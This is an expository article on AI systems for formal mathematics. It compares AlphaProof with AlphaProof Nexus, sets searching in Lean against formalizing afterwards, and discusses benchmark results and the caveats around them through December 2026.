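A claim about a shift over time also needs results from different times. The direct test would be to run agents A and D on the same problems with an older and a newer model and see whether the gap between the agents closes. For the earlier period, the paper reports only that simple loops had been weak on competition benchmarks and gives no scores.

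Adamczewski later tested other language models on the 492 OEIS conjectures that DeepMind had translated into Lean. His agent is a simple loop in which the model can use a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining budget. With at most $50 per conjecture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 (30%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. Agent D had resolved 44 (9%). A resolved conjecture cost the simple agents between $6 and $10 on average, and DeepMind's team told Adamczewski that its own average was roughly $10.

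This test covers the full set of conjectures, including those agent D failed to solve, so it avoids the selection problem in DeepMind's comparison. But the agents used different models. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 two and three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the improvement may come from the models rather than the simpler design. Adamczewski's loop organizes the work simply, but it also provides Python and the algebra system SageMath, which a model can use to calculate examples and test guesses before attempting a proof.

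Errors in translating the conjectures into Lean may also affect the comparison. DeepMind's mathematicians reviewed the 44 conjectures they counted, while Adamczewski used all 492 statements without checking them. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026), a mailing-list discussion of the results, readers soon found mistakes. One Lean statement conflated two sequences. Another allowed zero although the original conjecture was about positive integers, and the model disproved it with n = 0. Adamczewski advised readers to be sceptical of any conjecture that a model had settled for less than $5. Misformalizations would have to account for more than 100 of the 147 results to erase the whole lead over agent D, which seems unlikely.

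Adamczewski also compared simple and complex agents that used the same models. The complex version could delegate work to subagents, keep a lasting memory and maintain a to-do list. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture, it did no better than the simple loop. This supports DeepMind's view that complex agent designs now add little, although neither version included evolutionary search or a specialized prover such as AlphaProof.

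The basic agent, agent A, is also the only one that most mathematicians could hope to use a version of. Outsiders cannot use Nexus itself, as Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich points out in *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026). But a competent programmer could build a close copy of agent A, because DeepMind has published its pseudocode and full prompt, and its other main parts are Lean, SafeVerify and a commercial language model. The copy could use a newer model than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

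## How the 2026 design differs from the 2024 AlphaProof

A programmer who copies agent A can switch it to a newer language model without training anything. This would not work with AlphaProof, because it relies on a network that DeepMind trained specifically to write Lean.

AlphaProof Nexus is a separate system from the 2024 AlphaProof, not a retrained version of it. Agents A and C do not contain AlphaProof, and agents B and D only call it as a tool. An early version of the *Formal Conjectures* paper, which tested both, calls them "different systems rather than incremental versions of the same architecture".

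| | AlphaProof (2024) | AlphaProof Nexus (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the Lean code | A 3-billion-parameter network trained for Lean | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model used as it is |
| One step | One tactic | An edit to the file, which may add lemmas and definitions |
| Guide to the search | A learned estimate of how many tactics are still needed | Compiler messages and written notes, plus ratings of sketches in agents C and D |
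| Response to a hard problem | Further training on variants of the problem | More episodes and parallel attempts |
| Ordinary-language reasoning | Only outside the proof search | Before and between edits |
| Use of Lean's verdict | Reward in training, filter during the search, final check | Feedback to the model, final check |

### Special and general training

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that most academic groups probably could not afford AlphaProof's specialized training. Nexus needs no such training. Its users pay for each run, while Google pays to train Gemini, which it also sells for many other purposes.

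The 2026 design still uses reinforcement learning. Agents B and D include AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems that way, and Gemini's training used it too. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* reports reinforcement learning with methods that can draw on theorem-proving data, which could include informal proofs, Lean proofs or both.

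Google did not build a separate Gemini for Lean, but the general model has probably practised proving theorems. This qualifies a common description of recent progress, that many advances came from general models "without any special mathematical training" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). The shift that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe is therefore from training a separate prover to using a general model that has probably had some of the same training.

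### One tactic or a whole file

According to Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof's network read up to 1,024 tokens at a time in its first training stage, and the tactics it learned from Mathlib had at most 64 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro can read up to a million tokens and write up to 64,000, so it can process the whole file when it edits a proof, including earlier lemmas and notes. AlphaProof's network receives only the current goals and assumptions.

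AlphaProof can still state intermediate claims, because `have` is a tactic. Several of its published proofs use `have`, and others use the similar tactic `suffices`. But these claims exist only inside the proof of one theorem, and AlphaProof cannot add a definition or a separate lemma to the file.

### Estimates, messages and plans

AlphaProof has a numerical guide at every step. If the network estimates that a proof needs s more tactics, the search gives that route the value

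```
Q = 0.99^(s − 1)
```

A route one tactic from the end scores 1, a route with ten tactics left scores about 0.91, and one with forty left scores about 0.68. The network learned to estimate these scores from finished proofs, where the number of remaining tactics is known.

Agent A has no equivalent of AlphaProof's numerical values. It relies on Gemini's assessment of the argument, its notes from earlier episodes and Lean's messages. The ratings in agents C and D are closer to AlphaProof's values, but they come from a general model that was not trained on which sketches later became proofs.

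When Lean rejects a tactic, AlphaProof discards it without passing the error message to its network. Gemini receives the error message and can correct the specific mistake in its next edit. Lean's results update AlphaProof's parameters during training, but not Gemini's.

In the 2024 AlphaProof, language models translated the training problems, wrote variants of hard problems and suggested answers. A separate network wrote the proofs, without receiving a plan in ordinary language. At the 2024 Olympiad, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested 500 answers for a problem, and AlphaProof had ten minutes to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

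In Nexus, the model that makes the plan also writes the Lean code. In the example episode on Erdős problem 125, Gemini reasoned for five minutes before its first edit and concluded that the lower density should be zero. It then set the answer to False and began proving that answer.

### What happens on a hard problem

AlphaProof's strongest method, test-time reinforcement learning, changes the network itself, using hundreds of thousands of variants of each hard problem. Hubert and colleagues tested how much this helps on 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry:

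| Computing per problem | All problems | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Further training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Further training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

With the extra training, AlphaProof solved many more problems, but about four in five combinatorics problems remained unsolved even at the largest budget. Training for 500 TPU-days would cost about $26,000 per problem at the price Tsoukalas and colleagues used for AlphaProof, about $2.20 per TPU-hour.

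Nexus uses its computing for further episodes instead. Its prompt still recommends some of the same techniques, such as studying special cases and generalizations. AlphaProof uses the proof of a solved variant as training data, and the network has to find the useful steps again when it returns to the original problem. Nexus keeps a proved special case in the file as a lemma, which later lines can cite by name.

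One advantage of training is that it can improve the network at many similar steps, while a lemma helps only where its exact statement applies. Gemini itself does not get better at mathematics from one episode to the next.

### Why open problems need new lemmas

Competition problems have solutions that a well-prepared student can find in a few hours with standard tools. Mathlib already contains many of these tools as theorems. Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad, for instance, takes four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d with sum 1 and asks for a proof that

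```
(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1
```

AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. One applies Mathlib's theorem on the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. The other calls an automatic solver for inequalities and gives it a few expressions as hints. AlphaProof had to choose the right theorem and hints, but it did not need to invent a lemma.

Proofs of open problems often need statements that no library contains. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a Lean proof by the prover Aristotle using about a dozen lemmas, and directly matches only one of them to a Mathlib theorem. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated proofs from two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean. The proof for problem 1196 took 44 lemmas and theorems, the one for problem 1051 took 111, and a joint development for problems 164 and 1217 took 147. These counts are only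 a rough guide to scale because they depend on how finely the system divided each argument.

A good lemma makes the search for a long proof much smaller. If a proof needs 30 tactics and two look plausible at each step, there are 2³⁰ possible sequences, or about a billion. Two lemmas that divide the proof into three parts of ten tactics reduce this to 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072. A trained network would need to try far fewer sequences in either case. The example also assumes that somebody has already found the right lemmas, which may be the hardest part.

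Agent D's proof of problem 12(i) shows what finding them can involve. The problem asks for a large set in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones. The published proof first defines a function f that reads a number's binary digits as if they were in base 3. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so f(5) = 9 + 1 = 10. In simplified form, the function and its key lemma look like this:

```
def f : ℕ → ℕ
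  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => 3 * f ((n + 1) / 2) + (n + 1) % 2

lemma no_progression (a b c : ℕ) (h : f a + f b = 2 * f c) :
    a = c ∧ b = c := by
  sorry
```

The lemma means that no three different values of f are evenly spaced. It holds because every value has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3. Suppose f(a) + f(b) = 2f(c). Doubling f(c) gives only the digits 0 and 2, and adding f(a) and f(b) involves no carrying. At each place, the digits of f(a) and f(b) must therefore both be 0 or both be 1, so f(a) and f(b) are equal.

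Base 3 and evenly spaced numbers don't appear in the original question. The lemma becomes useful only once someone has decided to build the set from narrow, widely separated blocks. The proof defines seven more sequences to fix the blocks' positions and sizes. AlphaProof could in principle introduce such objects inside a proof, one tactic at a time, but its value estimates would have to favour these steps long before they made the goal easier.

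Problem 125 is a more direct test because the same prover tried to prove the same claim with and without extra lemmas. AlphaProof could prove that the lower density is zero only after Gemini had added two lemmas. One states that the ratio of suitable powers of 3 and 4 gets arbitrarily close to 1, and the other concerns the gap in the sums at such powers.

AlphaProof alone also failed on problem 138, whose proof is short once you have the idea of extending a colouring one number at a time. Its failures may come from missing ideas as much as from an inability to organize long arguments.

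### The Formal Conjectures comparison

The *Formal Conjectures* paper compares Gemini, AlphaProof and Nexus on the same 100 statements. The maintainers drew them at random from the statements in their collection that they had not marked as open. The sample contains 50 solved research results, 34 tests of definitions, 9 basic facts about new definitions and 7 textbook problems.

| System | What it could do | Cost per attempt | Proved |
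|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Write one complete proof, without feedback | Not published | 22.2% |
| AlphaProof | Run 1,000 search simulations | About $0.11 | 43.1% |
| AlphaProof | Run 16,000 search simulations | About $1.75 | 48.7% |
| Nexus, development version | Revise proofs with Lean's feedback and call AlphaProof | Up to $100 | 66.0% |

The AlphaProof costs are estimated from its computing time, at the same $2.20 per TPU-hour. The 3-billion-parameter AlphaProof ran without test-time reinforcement learning. The scores for Gemini and AlphaProof are averages over ten runs. An early version of the paper listed AlphaProof's scores as 45% and 50%.

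AlphaProof proved about twice as many statements as Gemini, even with the smaller search. This does not show that AlphaProof is better at mathematics, because Gemini had to write a whole proof without seeing any error messages, and one wrong theorem name was enough to make the proof fail. AlphaProof samples six tactics at a time, so 1,000 simulations let it test thousands of tactics in Lean and discard the bad ones.

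Nexus scored highest, but it also had by far the largest budget. For $100, AlphaProof could run for about 46 TPU-hours, nearly sixty times as long as in its larger test. More search would probably have raised its score only modestly, though. The comparison also lacks a run of Gemini with Lean's feedback but without AlphaProof or evolutionary search, which would show how much those two parts contributed.

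The version of Nexus tested was still under development, so its score may not match that of the published agent D. With only 100 statements, a score of 66% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points from the choice of problems alone. That is too small to explain the lead over AlphaProof, but it could explain small differences such as Claude Opus 5's lead over Nexus, which is two statements from a single run.

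The statements also limit the comparison. At least four cannot be proved as written, so no system could reach 100%. A system could score 50% without proving any research results. Many of the easier statements have public proofs. In an early count, the collection included proofs of 84% of its tests and 90% of its basic facts, but only 5% of its solved research results. At those rates, about 40 of the 100 statements would have had a proof in the collection. Gemini may have seen some of these proofs in training, though its score of 22.2% suggests it could not simply reproduce them.

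Even proving solved research results is a different task from proving open ones. A model may have been trained on the published argument and only need to translate it into Lean, which favours a general model trained on the literature. The collection's second test set contains open statements, on which every system started at 0% by definition, so it did not rank the three systems.

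## Searching in Lean or formalizing afterwards: the evidence up to December 2026

An AI system can reach a machine-checked proof in two ways. It can write Lean from the start and revise the file until the proof is complete, as Nexus does, or it can find a proof in ordinary language, which people or programs then translate into Lean. Aarhus University describes formal and informal systems as the two main lines of AI for research mathematics.

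Searching in Lean and formalizing afterwards differ in how early Lean starts checking the argument, but they overlap in practice. In Nexus, Gemini reasons in ordinary language between its edits, and Numina-Lean-Agent, which connects Claude Code to Lean, can request informal proofs from other models.

### What each route does well

Searching in Lean exposes mistakes early, because a step that doesn't follow fails at the next compilation, before the model builds more steps on it.

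The search also doesn't need experts to read its drafts. Nexus used about a million episodes on the Erdős problems it failed to solve, and no group of referees could have read that many drafts. For the second round of First Proof, thirty experts graded 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that grading every new system would take the same effort. However, the referees also assessed things that Lean can't check, such as novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations.

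Informal search is freer because a proof can cite any published theorem in one line. In Lean, that theorem must already be in Mathlib, or the model has to prove it first, which can take more work than the new argument. A model that works in Lean may therefore drop a good idea because Mathlib lacks the background theory. Searching informally also postpones formalization until there is a proof worth formalizing. But errors can stay hidden until then, and according to Scientific American, formalizing a proof by hand can take months or even years.

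### Proofs in ordinary language, February to July 2026

Google DeepMind also has an informal system, Aletheia. In February 2026 it solved six of the ten problems in the first round of First Proof, according to the majority judgement of experts. The solutions were not checked in Lean.

That spring Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. Nature reports that the strategy surprised specialists. The LeanMarathon system later translated a proof of this problem into Lean.

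On 20 May, the day before DeepMind released the Nexus paper, OpenAI announced a more important result. One of its internal models had found a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs. He conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n, meaning more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε > 0. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

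The original proof was 18 pages long and was formalized in Lean only afterwards, in 1.2 million lines, or about 67,000 lines per page. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the proof relies on a deep theorem that was missing from Mathlib, so the Lean version had to derive it from first principles. A system restricted to Lean would have had to build that theory during the search, before it was clear whether the idea would work. It could have left the theorem as `sorry` in the meantime, but Nexus accepts a proof only when no `sorry` remains.

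Some results need neither a search in Lean nor later formalization. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with the model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that polynomial maps satisfying a certain condition always have a polynomial inverse. The counterexample is an explicit map, so anyone with computer algebra software can check it by calculation. Most open problems require proving a general statement, which a calculation like this cannot do.

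### Results published with Lean proofs, August to December 2026

From August onwards, the most prominent results usually came with Lean proofs. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results by a model called Astra, including solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that all ten had Lean proofs, though mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems.

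On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more proofs, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 problems, of which OpenAI classed 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

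Only 42% of the model's 372 solutions had a complete Lean proof, and the rest were arguments that nobody had yet fully formalized. If the model had searched in Lean, as Nexus does, every solution would have been a complete Lean proof.

The remaining results could have come from either route, because a finished Lean proof does not show how the model found it. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. *From Solvers to Research* distinguishes three kinds of reproducibility: rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Anyone can recompile OpenAI's Lean files, but outsiders cannot rerun the search because they have no access to the model.

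Later in October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a Lean proof and researchers found simpler proofs within days. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) describes six papers and a Lean proof of the main result. The Lean proofs alone do not show whether Lean guided the search in either case.

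The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean on the same day. The formalization must therefore have been complete before the announcement, whereas the unit distance proof appeared in ordinary language first.

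Fast formalization removes much of the disadvantage of searching informally. A model can now search for an idea without being limited by gaps in Mathlib and still produce a proof that Lean accepts. Searching in Lean, however, still exposes errors before they waste further work.

However, very large Lean files may be of little use to later projects. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the building of reusable libraries. If someone adds the theory behind the unit distance proof to Mathlib in a general form, proofs found by later searches in Lean can cite it as freely as an informal proof does.

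### Another Lean agent built on a general model

Individual programmers have also built systems that search in Lean. Snyder's *Star Fleet Math* describes a desktop application that runs up to 20 agents at a time, each using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a separate problem. The agents can search a collection of Lean theorems and an index of research papers. A shared memory stores every theorem Lean has accepted, with its dependencies, so later proofs can use it. A Claude model reviews the finished answers, and Snyder can review them too.

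The site lists 27 proposed solutions to Erdős problems. One is for problem 123, which takes three whole numbers a, b and c, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, and asks whether every large integer is a sum of distinct numbers of the form aⁱbʲcᵏ, none of which divides another. With 2, 3 and 5, for example, 11 is 5 + 6. As worded, the question allows a = b = c = 1, in which case the only available number is 1 and the answer is trivially no. Snyder's Lean statement therefore requires all three numbers to be greater than 1. Someone has to make this kind of correction whether the search happens in Lean or the proof is formalized afterwards.

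### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 difficult open problems and accepts only Lean proofs. Bloom included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He roughly estimated that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

Fifty of the Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. A model can solve a task by proving the conjecture or its negation. A few tasks may be impossible because their conjectures can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

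Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has a command line, a text editor, algebra software and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023, but no internet access. The benchmark requires only the final answer to be in Lean, so a model can reason informally for as long as the budget allows instead of searching in Lean. Comparator, a checking tool similar to SafeVerify, compiles the submission in a separate container and replays the proof through the kernel.

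In the first evaluation, published on 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. The team had at first charged Astra's usage at about half its real price, so its runs could exceed the intended budget. Astra also disproved problem 1, but that result did not count because its corrected cost was $405.

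The team then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup. Counting every attempt, it solved five conjectures:

| Problem | What GPT-6 Astra proved | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of n whole numbers with all subset sums different can have a largest member below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | If removing very few edges makes every finite part of a network two-colourable, three colours are enough for the whole network. | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
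| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n whole numbers have at least a constant times √n different prime factors in total. | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough edges contains every tree of a given size. | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every rational α from 1 up to but not including 2, some two-colourable network has an edge threshold that grows like n^α. | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The edge threshold in problem 571 is the largest number of edges that a network on n points can have without containing a copy of the chosen network. Most of the remaining conjectures got two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded. Astra therefore succeeded on only a few problems, two of which it solved on every attempt.

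Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, has a surprisingly short proof. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture is that every network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. For k = 3, this means that any network with more than n/2 edges has two edges that share a point.

The proof puts the points in every possible order v₁, v₂, …, vₙ and counts how often an edge joins v₁ to some later point vⱼ. There are 2m ways to choose v₁ and vⱼ as the ends of an edge, n − 1 positions for vⱼ, and (n − 2)! ways to arrange the other points. The total is

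```
2m · (n − 1) · (n − 2)! = 2m · (n − 1)!
```

The main part of the proof is an induction on the tree, which shows that this total is at most C + (k − 2) · n!, where C counts the cases in which the points from v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of T that starts at v₁. If the network contains no copy of T, then C = 0, and dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must therefore contain T.

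A proof found by searching in Lean can still need translating into mathematics that people can use. Bloom wrote explanations of the five proofs in ordinary language, which he regards as placeholders until experts prepare full papers. For problem 74, the Lean theorem states only that a suitable limit on the number of removed edges exists, but its proof appears to give an explicit limit of about log n / log log n for a part with n points. For problem 1, Bloom restated the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

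### Why 2 of 68 and 9 of 353 are different measurements

The tasks behind the two success rates, 3% and 2.5%, can be very different even when they come from the same problem. For problem 138, Agent D proved that the gaps between consecutive van der Waerden numbers W(k) grow without limit, a side question that counts as one of its nine successes. FrontierMath Erdős includes the much harder question of whether W(k) eventually exceeds every exponential function of k. Where a problem has several versions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest.

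DeepMind instead attempted every open statement that volunteers had formalized, including variants and parts of problems. The nine successes came from seven numbered problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count four (26, 125, 152 and 846) as unambiguously resolved. The catalogue also lists problem 741 as solved, although the lower-density version of its first part is still open. Adamczewski and Bloom list problems 12 and 138 as open because agent D settled only parts or variants of them.

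The dates also matter because the benchmark includes only problems that were still open in August 2026, after people and AI systems had spent months solving the easier ones. Agent D could use up to 3,000 episodes per problem and had AlphaProof, while Astra had a $300 budget and a library of papers.

Two successes are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, the result would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. A proper comparison would require running both systems on the same problems with the same budget.

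### Tao's objections to announced successes

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao argued that most evidence about AI in research mathematics does not come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom summarize his argument as four objections, which apply both to searching in Lean and to formalizing afterwards.

The most basic objection is reporting bias, because "Successes are announced and failures are not." After the August announcement, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had also tried other major problems without success, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, only 1% to 2% of which succeeded. The Nexus paper avoids this bias in its two large runs by reporting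 all 353 and all 492 attempts, but not for the problems that mathematicians picked individually. OpenAI's October release did better on this point than its August one. Leech and colleagues report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a full or partial result on about 9%.

Tao also objects that companies often leave out the cost. Tsoukalas and colleagues give the cost of successful runs but no total that includes the failures, so they only partly answer this objection. For the October release, Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

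Another objection is that mathematicians may steer a model towards a solution through their prompts. DeepMind published its prompts, and agent D worked on the Erdős problems without mathematical hints. People changed the formal statements of problems 125 and 741 after the first proofs, but to correct the questions rather than to suggest an argument. For Ben Green's problem 57, the team supplied a candidate counterexample, which is substantial help.

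The last objection is contamination, where a solution may already be in the literature and in the model's training data. The Nexus paper cannot fully answer this objection. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions in the literature. Nexus did more than find references, because it proved its theorems in Lean, but the argument needed for problem 846 had been in print since 2024. Contamination is often a matter of degree, because recombining known techniques can be real research.

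The Science Media Center Germany reports that mathematicians who had used AI in their own work on the Navier–Stokes equations feared that their inputs had contributed to AI companies' later results. The companies denied this. Lean can't settle such disputes, because a copied proof compiles just as an original one does.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids the simplest form of contamination by using open problems. According to Epoch AI, every model it had tested by late October had a published training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. Adamczewski and Bloom add to Tao's four objections that different models rarely attempt the same problems under the same conditions, which the benchmark also addresses. The Nexus paper compares only Gemini models, and only on nine problems.

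### Publication in *Science*

The Nexus paper appeared in *Science* on 8 October 2026, two days after OpenAI's large release. The accompanying commentary argued that the age of AI for research-level mathematics had arrived, according to Zhang (2026) in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, an article from China's *Science and Technology Daily*. DeepMind's team was more cautious and considered it unrealistic at that stage to expect Nexus to solve problems that need new theories.

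Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich called the paper an interesting data point for May 2026, but much less significant than the proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. He praised DeepMind for publishing each result in Lean alongside a human-written version in ordinary language.

The later results are more important mathematically, but they do not show that informal search works better. They came from newer models, some of them internal, and the companies have disclosed little about how those models used Lean. A direct test would run one model twice on the same problems with the same budget, once with Lean available throughout the search and once with Lean available only after the model had written an informal proof.
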